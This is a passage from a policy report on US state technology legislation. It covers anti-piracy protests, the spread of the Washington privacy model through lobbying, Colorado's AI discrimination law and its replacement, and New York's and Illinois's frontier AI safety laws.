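The memory may also fade as members leave and new ones arrive with no experience of the blackout. CNews noted that piracy had caused little heated public debate in the United States in recent years. Legis1's *House Committee Weighs Copyright, AI and Anti-Piracy Web Reforms* (2026) describes concern about piracy from both parties at a House hearing that June. Yet the first blocking bill after 2012 came from Lofgren, who had opposed SOPA and remembered the protest well. She could claim to have fixed SOPA's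 faults more credibly than its old supporters could. The protest deterred members from introducing a blocking bill for 13 years, and it may deter them from passing one for longer, because no such bill has yet faced a floor vote that could provoke another protest.

### Could AI companies stage a similar protest?

AI companies could use their products to campaign against a bill, as websites did in 2012. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could display a warning about the bill and a link for contacting legislators. The tactic would work best against a law that threatened something people used every day. Most of the AI safety bills described so far would not, since users would hardly notice if a developer had to publish a safety plan or hire an auditor. A state order to shut down a popular model would affect users directly, especially if it interrupted their work without warning.

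A protest by AI companies would also be less credible than the 2012 blackout, which included Wikipedia's volunteers and many small sites. Chris Dodd, who then led the film industry's trade association, called the blackout an abuse of power, and that complaint would be more convincing if aimed at a few large companies defending their own products. Safety groups could reduce the risk by drafting shutdown powers so that users keep access to an older model wherever that is safe. This would be much easier before a bill becomes famous, because opponents may no longer trust a concession afterwards, as Smith and Leahy found.

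## Consumer privacy laws and the failed Washington bill that other states copied

Technology companies defended existing law against SOPA, but they sometimes ask for new laws. Microsoft and Amazon supported the Washington Privacy Act, which Senator Reuven Carlyle introduced in their home state in January 2019. It failed, and Washington still has no general privacy law. But by July 2026, 22 other states had passed laws built on the bill's framework.

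### Two models for a privacy law

California passed the country's first general consumer privacy law in 2018. It began as a ballot initiative, which its proponents withdrew when the legislature passed a similar bill (Francis 2025, *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law*). In 2020 California voters approved a second initiative, which strengthened the law and created the California Privacy Protection Agency. Common Sense Media later tried to use a ballot initiative to put pressure on the legislature over chatbots, as the privacy campaign had in 2018.

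Amazon opposed the 2018 bill. In an internal document that year, its policy staff wrote, "We strongly prefer no regulation," and added that they would try to narrow any regulation that became inevitable. Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* (2021) draws on hundreds of internal documents, including this one.

Carlyle's bill offered legislators another model. The table, which draws mainly on Francis, compares California's law with the Washington model as other states have enacted it.

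| | California's law | Washington model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary personal data | People can opt out of its sale | People can opt out of its sale, of targeted advertising and of profiling for important decisions, such as those on loans |
| Sensitive data, such as health or precise location | Companies may use it until a person tells them to limit its use | Companies need consent first |
| Enforcement | Attorney general and privacy agency | Attorney general only |
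| Private right of action | Only for data breaches | None |
| Detailed regulations | Officials have broad power to write them | Few states give officials that power |
| Exemptions | Covers data about employees and business contacts | Exempts such data, and often nonprofits, universities and organisations under federal health or financial privacy laws |

People disagreed about which model protected consumers better. The Washington bill went beyond California's original law in some respects, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *A New U.S. Model for Privacy* (2020). The forum, a think tank that also published Francis's study, receives funding from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. EFF acknowledged that the bill covered some uses of data that California's law didn't, but said it fell far short of that law overall. The consent rule for sensitive data is stricter than California's, but it may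 not help people much if they can't sue and the attorney general has too few staff to enforce it.

### Why Washington never passed its own bill

The Senate passed Carlyle's bill 46 to 1 in 2019, according to GeekWire's *Washington state pioneered a privacy model for the nation*. Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship, and Smith (2019) recalls in *Washington State Privacy Act* that the bill "looked like a sure thing". But consumer groups objected, the House rewrote the bill, and the two chambers couldn't agree.

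Some critics thought Microsoft had too much influence over the text. *Laboratories of Capture*, a critical report by Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland for the campaign group Issue One, says that the company's president, Brad Smith, phoned legislators to win their support, and that one of its policy directors, Ryan Harkins, crossed out parts of the final draft he disliked.

In 2020 both chambers passed a version of the bill, but the House wanted individuals to be able to sue and the Senate did not. Large technology companies backed the Senate's version, while consumer groups and the attorney general's office backed the House's, The Stranger reported. The Senate passed the bill again in 2021, by 48 to 1. The House did not pass a version before the session ended, according to Bloomberg Law's *Washington Privacy Act Fails Again After Lawmakers Divided* (2021).

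Carlyle blamed trial lawyers, who he said "were not enthusiastic about giving up a right of private action against big tech". Representative Shelley Kloba has introduced a stricter version every year since 2021, and none has reached the House floor.

Carlyle's bill passed the Senate nearly unanimously twice, and its text improved from year to year. But the dispute over lawsuits remained unsettled because each side preferred no law to the other's version. Kloba told GeekWire in August 2026 that she might now let people sue over some violations and leave the rest to the attorney general, which could produce a compromise.

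### How the text reached Virginia and other states

Virginia passed a law based on the Washington bill in early 2021, within about six weeks of its introduction in Virginia. State senator Dave Marsden, the Virginia bill's author, told The Markup that an Amazon lobbyist had written the first draft (*Tech Industry Groups Are Watering Down Attempts at Privacy Regulation*, 2022). Microsoft and Amazon testified in favour of the bill.

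Amazon's political donations in Virginia grew from $27,750 in 2016 to $277,500 in 2020, according to Zeng and colleagues. At a hearing, Marsden introduced a speaker from the Future of Privacy Forum as an expert who was "not advocating for any position or any industry". He said that the forum had some corporate funding, but he didn't mention that Amazon had referred him to the forum and told him that Amazon was a funder.

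Amazon said Reuters had relied on incomplete drafts of documents and drawn the wrong conclusions. But Marsden himself confirmed who drafted Virginia's bill, so that evidence doesn't depend on the documents.

Lobbyists then recommended Virginia's law as a model for other states. In Alaska, industry groups wrote to legislators urging them to adopt it. In Utah, a lobbyist for the State Privacy and Security Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, helped develop the 2022 law and told a committee he hoped other states would copy it. In Connecticut, Senator James Maroney said the legislature's lawyers "took the Virginia language and applied Connecticut terminology", according to The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* (2021).

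The same investigation examined 20 state proposals and found that 14 used Virginia's framework or something weaker. Not all of these came from lobbyists. The legislators who wrote the Illinois and Kentucky bills said they hadn't consulted the industry and had looked at what other states were doing. Once one legislature had passed the text, legislators in other states could find it themselves.

By the end of 2025, 18 of the 19 states with general privacy laws had followed the Washington model, by Francis's count. Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont joined them in 2026 with laws that Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) describes as largely Virginia-style. That brings the total to 22 of 23 states, with California the only exception. Byte Back (2026) counts 24 states, probably because it includes Florida, where most of the law applies only to certain companies with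 revenue above $1 billion.

### The industry's case for a common standard

Companies argue that a shared model makes it cheaper to comply with many states' laws and still gives people useful rights. Amazon told Reuters that it had opposed "poorly crafted" state bills partly because it preferred a national law to a "patchwork". Andrew Kingman, who speaks for the State Privacy and Security Coalition, said businesses need "predictability and stability". TechNet warned that the cost of lawsuits over honest mistakes could put companies of any size out of business.

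The first part of this argument is reasonable, because a company that has built a system for deletion requests in Virginia can use much of it in Connecticut. But a common standard could also allow private lawsuits, so companies need a reason other than uniformity to oppose them.

The laws are also becoming less uniform. Colorado and Connecticut added protections to the model, some from California's law. In 2026 Republican states were loosening the model while Democratic ones tightened it, according to ArentFox Schiff's *New State Privacy Laws Signal Growing Partisan Divide* (2026). Alabama, for instance, exempts businesses with fewer than 500 employees if they don't sell personal data. Vermont's law can apply to a company that handles sensitive data on only 3,000 residents.

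These differences lend some support to Carlyle's view that a state should pass a basic law first and improve it later. Moore & Van Allen's *Privacy in Bloom* (2026) reports that even Virginia moved to ban the sale of precise location data in 2026. States with the Washington model also had a head start on regulating AI, because the model already let people opt out of automated profiling for important decisions. But states have been slower to improve enforcement, and none of the 22 laws built on the model lets people sue under it.

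### What happened to stricter bills

Connecticut's Senate majority leader, Bob Duff, introduced a bill with a private right of action in 2020. He said the hearing room was "filled with every single lobbyist I've ever known in Hartford". The bill failed, and so did his revised version in 2021. In 2022 the state passed Maroney's bill, which did not allow private lawsuits, after Maroney had negotiated the wording with Kingman. Consumer Reports supported it only to prevent something weaker, according to Zeng and colleagues.

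In 2021, the North Dakota House voted 75 to 19 against a bill that required consent for tracking and allowed lawsuits. Only companies and trade groups testified at its hearing, and all of them opposed it. In Florida, a Senate committee removed the private right of action from a bill that its author had modelled on California's law.

In Oklahoma, Democrat Collin Walke and Republican majority leader Josh West wrote a bill, supported by both parties, to ban the sale of personal data without consent and let people sue. Walke said AT&T's lobbyists persuaded House leaders to delay a hearing, then spent a day pulling members off the floor to talk to them. He accepted a "Virginia-esque" version to get the bill through the Senate, but some companies still resisted and it died there without a hearing. Oklahoma passed a Virginia-style law in March 2026, after seven years of attempts, according to Perkins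 Coie's *Oklahoma and Alabama Headline Busy Spring Privacy Legislation* (2026).

### Vermont's private right of action

Vermont came closest to passing a stricter law. H.121, by Republican Representative Michael Marcotte, passed the House 139 to 3 and cleared the legislature in May 2024. EPIC and Consumer Reports supported it, and advertising groups and the Vermont Chamber of Commerce opposed it. The bill would have let people sue over misuse of sensitive data or breaches of health data confidentiality. EPIC's *Vermont Senate Sustains Governor's Veto of Vermont Privacy Act* says this right to sue would have applied largely to big companies, and it would have expired in January 2029.

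Governor Phil Scott, a Republican, vetoed the bill on 13 June. He wrote that the private right of action would make Vermont "a national outlier", according to Foley & Lardner's *Vermont Governor Vetoes Data Privacy Act* (2024). He also objected to its rules on children's online services and to definitions that he thought would burden small and medium-sized businesses. *Vermont Governor Vetoes Comprehensive Data Privacy Bill* (Miller, 2024) reports that he wanted a law more like Connecticut's.

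Scott was right that the provision was unusual, but one reason was that lobbyists had kept private lawsuits out of other states' laws. Each state that adopted the Washington model made stricter laws elsewhere look more extreme.

Vermont's legislators tried to override the veto, which legislators in California almost never do. The House voted 128 to 17 in favour, but the override got only 14 of the 20 votes it needed in the Senate. Senator Ann Cummings, a Democrat who voted to uphold the veto, said legislators had to "make sure the business community supports this", according to the Vermont Chamber's *Senators Listen to Vermont Businesses, Uphold Veto on Data Privacy*. The Chamber promised to work on a bill closer to the laws of neighbouring states.

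Another attempt stalled in 2025. In May 2026 the legislature passed S.71, sponsored by Senator Alison Clarkson and five colleagues, and Scott signed it on 16 June, two years after his veto. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until mid-2029 companies get 60 days to fix a violation before the state can act. The law is still stricter than most laws on the Washington model. Companies may collect only data that is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to their purpose, and they must disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models.

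EPIC and Consumer Reports, two of the main backers of H.121, urged legislators to vote against its successor, S.71, in the hope of getting a stronger law later, according to EPIC's *Vermont Governor Signs Data Privacy Bill* (2026). A later bill can therefore pursue the same aim without the original backers' support if legislators settle for what the governor and local businesses will accept.

### Newsom's vetoes of two privacy bills

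California's privacy law lets people use a browser setting that sends every website they visit a signal not to sell their data. Companies must obey the signal, but not every browser offered the setting. In 2024 legislators passed AB 3048, which would have required browsers and mobile operating systems to include it. Advertising groups asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill, and he did so that September.

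Newsom objected to imposing the duty on operating systems because no major mobile operating system had such an option. He noted that most browsers already offered the setting or let users add it with a plug-in. He thought it best if "design questions are first addressed by developers, rather than by regulators", according to 4As' *California Governor Signs a Bundle of AI Privacy Legislation*.

He signed a successor, AB 566, in 2025. According to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, it applies to browsers from January 2027 and leaves out operating systems. Leaving out operating systems met his most specific objection but not his broader one, since the state still tells browser makers what to build. Complying costs them little, though, because many already offered the setting. Browser makers may include it in every state to avoid maintaining a separate Californian version. This would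 also help people in states such as Colorado and Connecticut, whose laws recognise the signal too.

Newsom vetoed a much broader proposal, Assemblymember Chris Ward's AB 1542, on 27 September 2026. The bill would have banned selling or sharing sensitive data, even with consent, including data on health, precise location, immigration status and union membership. The Assembly passed it with 42 votes, one more than it needed, and the Senate by 31 to 4, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1542* (2026). Consumer Reports (2026) supported the bill, and the state's privacy agency had signalled support.

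Newsom called the "categorical ban" a "step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*. He worried about taking the choice away from consumers altogether and said the state budget didn't adequately cover the cost, Mondaq reports.

The Network Advertising Initiative, a trade group, had also objected to banning sales that people had agreed to. Its *NAI Urges Governor Newsom to Veto AB 1542* asked instead for a consent requirement, which it said would align California with "the national standard". This is the Washington model's rule, and it is now common enough for advertisers to recommend it to California, which passed its privacy law first. The rule would still be stricter than California's current one, so Ward could gain something by accepting it.

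Ward could also try a bill that only bans selling precise location data. Consumer Reports published a model bill for such a ban in 2026. It is unclear whether he will bring back either version in 2027, or whether Becerra would sign the original.

### Why a failed bill became the standard

Companies most likely promoted the Washington text because they feared California's. Amazon's documents show that it would have preferred no law at all. Experts told The Markup that the industry's push for milder state laws grew after California acted in 2018 and 2020. California's law therefore helped to spread the Washington bill, which might otherwise have attracted much less corporate support.

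Francis suggests that states also chose the Washington text because it was simpler and more stable. Initiatives, amendments and regulations kept changing California's law, which made it hard to copy. This probably put some legislators off California's version, but a state could have taken the simpler text and added a right for consumers to sue, as Washington's House and Vermont's legislature tried to do. Bills that included that right either failed or had it removed, which fits the industry's priorities better than a preference for simple drafting.

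Industry support did not guarantee success. The bill failed in Washington, where House members insisted on allowing private lawsuits, and Oklahoma took years to pass even a Virginia-style law. But companies had lobbyists in many states who could recommend the same text wherever legislators were willing to take it, so Carlyle's work was useful to them even though his own state rejected it.

If the same process applies to AI, the bills most likely to spread are those that large developers prefer to a stricter law they fear, whether or not the bills passed in the states where they were first introduced. Provisions that developers oppose should disappear from the copies. If several states adopted a strict AI law despite developers' continued opposition, that would be good evidence against this explanation.

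## Colorado's AI discrimination law and the bills modelled on it

In May 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, the first broad American law against discrimination by AI. Its author hoped other states would use it as a framework, as they had used Washington's privacy bill. But Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, and Connecticut's governor blocked one two years in a row by threatening a veto. Colorado replaced its own law in May 2026, before it took effect.

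### What the 2024 law required

Banks may use software to score loan applications, and employers may use it to rank job applicants. Such software can disadvantage one group without anyone intending it, and SB 24-205 applied regardless of intent.

The law covered "high-risk" systems, meaning any AI that made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in one, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). A decision was consequential if it significantly affected someone's access to education, employment, loans, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or the cost of any of these. AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and could change the result. A tool that ranked applicants would therefore count even if a manager made the final choice.

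Both developers and "deployers", the businesses that use the systems, had to take "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. If a company followed the steps set out in the law, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise. For a deployer, the steps included running a risk management programme and completing an impact assessment every year and after any major change to the system. The assessment, which the deployer could write itself, had to describe the system's purpose and data, any risk of discrimination, and what the deployer had done to reduce it.

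Deployers also had to tell people about the software before it contributed to a decision. Anyone who received an unfavourable decision could learn the reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. Only the attorney general could enforce the law. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the risk programme and assessments under certain conditions, but they still had to take reasonable care and give people the required notices.

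### A signature "with reservations"

Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez wrote the law, which passed the Senate 28 to 7 and the House 41 to 22, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). Governor Jared Polis's administration had asked Rodriguez to settle for a task force, while the attorney general's office worried that the bill had too few safeguards.

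The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that the Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, called the process "rushed". The association argued that people couldn't tell whether software had discriminated against them, so they would appeal any decision they disliked.

Polis, a Democrat who had founded internet companies, signed the bill on 17 May. In a letter to legislators, he warned of a "complex compliance regime" and a patchwork of state laws. He urged them to improve the law before it took effect in February 2026. He had told reporters that the delay left "ample time" for changes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote that his statement "sounded more like a veto" and presented it as a warning to other states.

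Polis may have signed a bill stricter than he wanted because he expected to renegotiate it. But once he signed it, the strict version would take effect unless legislators acted, whereas a veto would have left Colorado with no law. This gave Rodriguez a bargaining advantage that his ally in Connecticut, Senator James Maroney, never had.

### Where the text came from

Rodriguez and Maroney had written identical bills for 2024, hoping to give other states a common framework. Maroney had also started a working group of state legislators in 2023, which grew from about 60 members to more than 200, from at least 45 states, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) ran the group's meetings. Rodriguez sat on the steering committee, as did Michelle Maldonado of Virginia, Giovanni Capriglione of Texas and Kristen Gonzalez,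 a sponsor of New York's AI warning bill.

The group could circulate a draft bill, but it was not an organised backer. In the open letter *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation* (IAPP), members promised draft model bills for 2025 but noted that one member's bill did not imply endorsement by the others.

Workday, which sells software for managing staff, had a clearer commercial interest. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* compared a confidential model bill from the company with state bills introduced in early 2024 and found closely matching language in six states, including Connecticut. Maroney said he considered Workday's ideas after the company sent him its text. Workday said it had not engaged with Colorado's legislators, but Rodriguez acknowledged that Connecticut's bill had influenced his. Workday's ideas could therefore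 have reached Colorado through Connecticut's bill, much as states that copied Virginia's privacy law also copied Amazon's draft.

Workday's model covered only tools designed to be the "controlling factor" in a decision. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology said this created "a loophole that swallows the entire law", since an employer could always claim that a human was in control. Colorado's law instead used a "substantial factor" test, which was much harder to avoid. But the state did adopt two features of the model that critics disliked: impact assessments instead of independent audits, and no private right of action.

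Consumer groups and unions were therefore lukewarm about these bills. Scherer told The Colorado Sun that Colorado's law was "as good as I could hope for" given its origins, though he thought its enforcement was very weak. EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America both asked the working group for a private right of action, and the federation also criticised overly broad exemptions, according to *CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers*. The communications workers' union, CWA, was harsher, and its *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026) lists as "bad legislation" the "Workday Bills" in at least 11 states, including Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia.

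### How Colorado replaced its own law

A week after Polis signed the bill, business groups wrote to him that "the overwhelming majority of our concerns remain unaddressed" (AFSA, *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis*, 2024). By mid-June, Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser had publicly agreed to revise the law. In December, the software trade body BSA (2024) proposed limiting the law to systems specifically designed or modified to make consequential decisions. Under that proposal, an employer who used a general chatbot to sort job applications might not have been covered.

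In 2025 legislators postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, and on 24 April the federal government moved to join the case. This was its first intervention in a challenge to a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended disparities between groups but exempted some uses of AI meant to increase diversity.

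Three days later a judge suspended enforcement until the court could rule on xAI's request for an injunction. Weiser had joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case's deadlines, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

Rodriguez's replacement bill, SB 26-189, reached the Senate on 1 May. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6 within nine days, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May. The table compares the two laws. Its description of the new law comes from the General Assembly's summary, which predates the House's amendments.

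| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Technology that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision |
| Fields covered | Eight | Seven, without legal services |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | No separate duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
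| Risk programme and impact assessments | Required of most deployers | Not required |
| Developers | Give deployers documentation, publish a summary of risks and report discrimination to the attorney general | Give deployers documentation and tell them about major updates |
| Notice | Before the decision | When the person encounters the system |
| After an unfavourable decision | Reasons, correction of data and an appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data and human review on request |
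| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, after 60 days' notice if the company can fix the violation |
| Start | February 2026, later June 2026 | January 2027 |

A company can now comply with Colorado's law without first checking whether its software discriminates, but it can still be sued under older laws. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that SB 26-189 voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a company's own discrimination. A vendor therefore can't pass all of its liability to customers by contract.

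Rodriguez's replacement law covers nearly all the decisions his first law did, but it requires less of companies. McNerney made California's bill on firing by software cover fewer decisions but regulate them more strictly. Rodriguez told CBS News that his first law was "pretty aggressive" and that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead" of his time, according to *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

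The long delay helped win Polis's signature, but it also left the law easy to repeal. No applicant had yet won an appeal under it, and few companies could have finished paying for compliance, so hardly anyone had a personal stake in keeping it. That same spring, Colorado repair groups successfully defended a law that was already in force.

### Virginia and Texas

Maldonado's bill, HB 2094, narrowly passed both chambers of Virginia's legislature in February 2025. Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting “algorithmic discrimination”* (2025) reports a common view that the bill was friendlier to business than Colorado's law. But Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on 24 March. He called it "a burdensome artificial intelligence regulatory framework", according to Baker Botts' *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025). The law firm Ogletree Deakins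 reports that he was particularly concerned about start-ups and small businesses. The House upheld the veto on 2 April.

Virginia got a new governor in January 2026, which could have tested whether Youngkin was the only obstacle to the bill, but it is unclear whether anyone reintroduced it. MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* singles out new laws in Colorado and Connecticut, so Virginia had probably not enacted a similar law by then. Unless a similar bill reached the new governor, it is impossible to know whether she would have signed it. Supporters would also have had a harder case to make in 2026, because Colorado was rewriting the law they wanted to copy.

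In Texas, Capriglione narrowed his own bill before the state enacted it in 2025. His first draft was so broad that critics on the right accused the Future of Privacy Forum of bringing European-style regulation to the states. The forum replied that it had played no role in the bill and that Capriglione had worked with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group. The forum stopped running the legislators' working group in February 2025 because of the dispute. Capriglione's bill had changed by late March, according to the National Law Review's *US State AI Legislation* (2025).

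### Connecticut's third attempt

Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, said in 2024 that he would veto Maroney's bill, SB 2, and it died. In 2025 a new SB 2 passed the Senate after a last-minute deal, but the House declined to vote on it after Lamont again threatened a veto, according to CT Mirror.

Maroney's third attempt, SB 5, passed the Senate 32 to 4 and the House 131 to 17 in 2026, and Lamont signed it in late May. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes 39 sections on subjects including companion chatbots, children's social media and labels for AI-generated content. The law also protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, using definitions similar to those in California's SB 53.

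The law leaves out the general framework for high-risk systems. Its rules on automated decisions cover only employment, and they require neither risk assessments nor bias audits. From October 2027, employers must tell workers and applicants when software plays a substantial part in a decision and what data it uses. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, point out that the law doesn't address "algorithmic discrimination". But it does prevent employers from defending themselves against a discrimination claim by blaming the software, and it lets courts consider any testing for bias.

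Connecticut also set a higher threshold than either Colorado law. The software's output must "meaningfully alter" the outcome, which Byte Back expects to exclude more routine uses. Even after Colorado weakened its law, it is still the broader of the two and gives people a right to human review. Rodriguez may therefore have gained something by getting the first version signed, though Polis and Lamont may simply have wanted different things.

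Maroney's concessions only partly explain why SB 5 passed. Lamont had asked for his own bills that year on children's social media, chatbots and a "sandbox", a programme that lets companies test AI under lighter rules. Legislators added parts of these to SB 5, so a veto would also have blocked measures Lamont wanted. The simple veto bargaining model can't represent such a trade, because its bills differ only in strictness. Attorney General William Tong's early support may have helped too, and House Republicans said the bill had addressed many of their worries about small businesses.

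### Why the 2024 law did not spread

The cost to ordinary businesses is the most convincing explanation. Colorado's law would have applied to landlords, lenders, hospitals and employers across the state, while SB 53 puts its main duties on a few very large AI developers. The businesses Colorado's law covered already belonged to chambers of commerce and trade bodies that could lobby for them, so the law met resistance even though Olson's theory suggests that costs spread so thinly might not provoke much. Polis, Youngkin and Lamont all worried about the burden on business, although they were not all from the same party. When Rodriguez and Maroney removed the assessments, their new bills passed easily.

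The lack of a strong backer probably mattered too. Workday welcomed Colorado's law and hoped other states would "align", but agreed with Polis that it needed improvement. Consumer groups wanted a stricter law. Most companies had little reason to promote Colorado's law because, unlike Washington's privacy text, it was itself the strict option.

Federal pressure came too late to explain most of the failures. Lamont first threatened a veto in 2024 and Youngkin issued his in March 2025, both before President Trump's executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. But Youngkin's veto encouraged opponents already "buoyed by the Trump administration", according to Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025). The lawsuit probably affected the details of Colorado's new law, which drops the diversity exemption the Justice Department had attacked. It may also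 have hurried legislators, but they already faced a 30 June deadline, and Polis had been asking for changes for two years.

Opponents elsewhere used Colorado's troubles as an argument, as the U.S. Chamber did early on with Polis's letter. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) reports that the state's retreat pushed others towards disclosure rules. But *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) had already found legislators moving from sweeping frameworks to narrower transparency bills seven months before Colorado replaced its law. Polis's public criticism of the model also didn't stop Virginia's legislature from passing its own version nine months later, though it may have made it easier for Youngkin to refuse the bill. Because Colorado's law never took effect, its supporters had no evidence to show critics that it worked at a reasonable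 cost.

Frontier AI bills avoid much of the cost problem because small businesses don't train the largest models. These bills are more vulnerable to a long delay before their requirements take effect. California's chatbot law gives companies until 2029 to complete their first audits, so opponents have even more time to remove that requirement than they had in Colorado.

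## How New York and Illinois took up California's AI safety law

Like Colorado's governor, New York's Kathy Hochul signed an AI bill she thought needed changing, but she made legislators agree to the changes first. The bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, covers developers of the most capable models. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 resembled SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed in California, but the version that takes effect in January 2027 mostly copies SB 53, which he signed. Illinois then borrowed from both states and added a yearly independent audit.

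### The bill New York's legislature passed

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the RAISE Act. In a memo on the first draft, Bores said developers should have a safety plan, let a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major incidents, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Legislators removed the outside review and the whistleblower protections before the final vote. Bores's office argued that New York's labour law already protected most of these whistleblowers.

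The bill they passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. It also covered models costing more than $5 million that were "distilled", or trained on a larger model's output. The bill would have required developers to publish a safety protocol and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It would have barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as 100 deaths from a biological weapon. The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as well as court orders requiring companies to comply.

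New York's bill passed in June, about nine months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Its 10²⁶ and $100 million thresholds, ban on dangerous releases and 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents all match SB 1047. They could not have come from SB 53, which had no such rules for developers until after an expert report in mid-June. By this report's definition, the June text is a successor to SB 1047 in another state.

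### Signing a bill in order to replace it

Hochul had until the end of 2025 to act, and by then Newsom had signed SB 53. She reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless legislators replaced its whole text with California's. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that her opening proposal copied SB 53 nearly word for word and that the talks at first stalled. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the weaker text to pressure from the technology industry. Gounardes's office said large technology firms had spent millions on lobbying (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025).

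On 19 December Hochul signed the June text unchanged, after legislators promised to replace it with a second bill containing chapter amendments. She wrote in her approval memo that the original would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators introduced the second bill in early January, and she signed it on 27 March 2026.

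The June text was due to take effect around 19 March, 90 days after Hochul signed it, so it seems to have been in force for about a week before the amendments replaced it. If legislators had broken their promise to pass the amendments, New York would have kept the stricter law, though Hochul could have punished them by vetoing their other bills.

This practice changes the veto bargaining in the earlier example, where a reluctant governor whose ideal was 3 would sign a bill at 6. If she can propose her own text, she can offer 3, which the legislature still prefers to no law. A New York governor can therefore reject most of a bill's content without a veto.

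### What New York copied and what it kept

The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes its main terms from SB 53. Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they manage "catastrophic risk". They must also release a report with each new model and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York copied the framework requirements and the definition of catastrophic risk from California.

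Legislators dropped the release ban and the coverage of distilled models, and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. The amended law doesn't expressly let the attorney general seek a court order. Its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, whereas the June text used spending on computing power as the test. A start-up that raised billions from investors and trained a very capable model could therefore avoid most of the law until its revenue passed that threshold.

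The final law also defines an incident more narrowly. The June text required a developer to report the theft of a model if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the final law, a theft or loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury or falls under another part of the definition. Many of the AI cyberattacks of 2026 would probably not have qualified as incidents.

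Gounardes and Bores won some changes to Hochul's first offer. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days, counted from when they have good reason to believe one has occurred. Their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, rather than how they "approach" them, as in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, paid for by the developers, can write further rules and consider new reporting requirements. That power may matter most, because the office can tighten disclosure without another vote in the legislature. Bores said the deal "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety", according to Route Fifty.

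### Illinois adds an audit

Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech carried SB 315 through the Illinois legislature in May 2026. The House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (Airia, *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, making Illinois the third state with such a law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Pritzker wanted the bill, so its sponsors did not have to bargain with him over a threatened veto.

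The table compares the three laws. The Illinois column mainly follows the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is the version printed after the first chamber's vote. The start dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
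|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Published framework | How the developer "approaches" catastrophic risks | In detail, how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" them |
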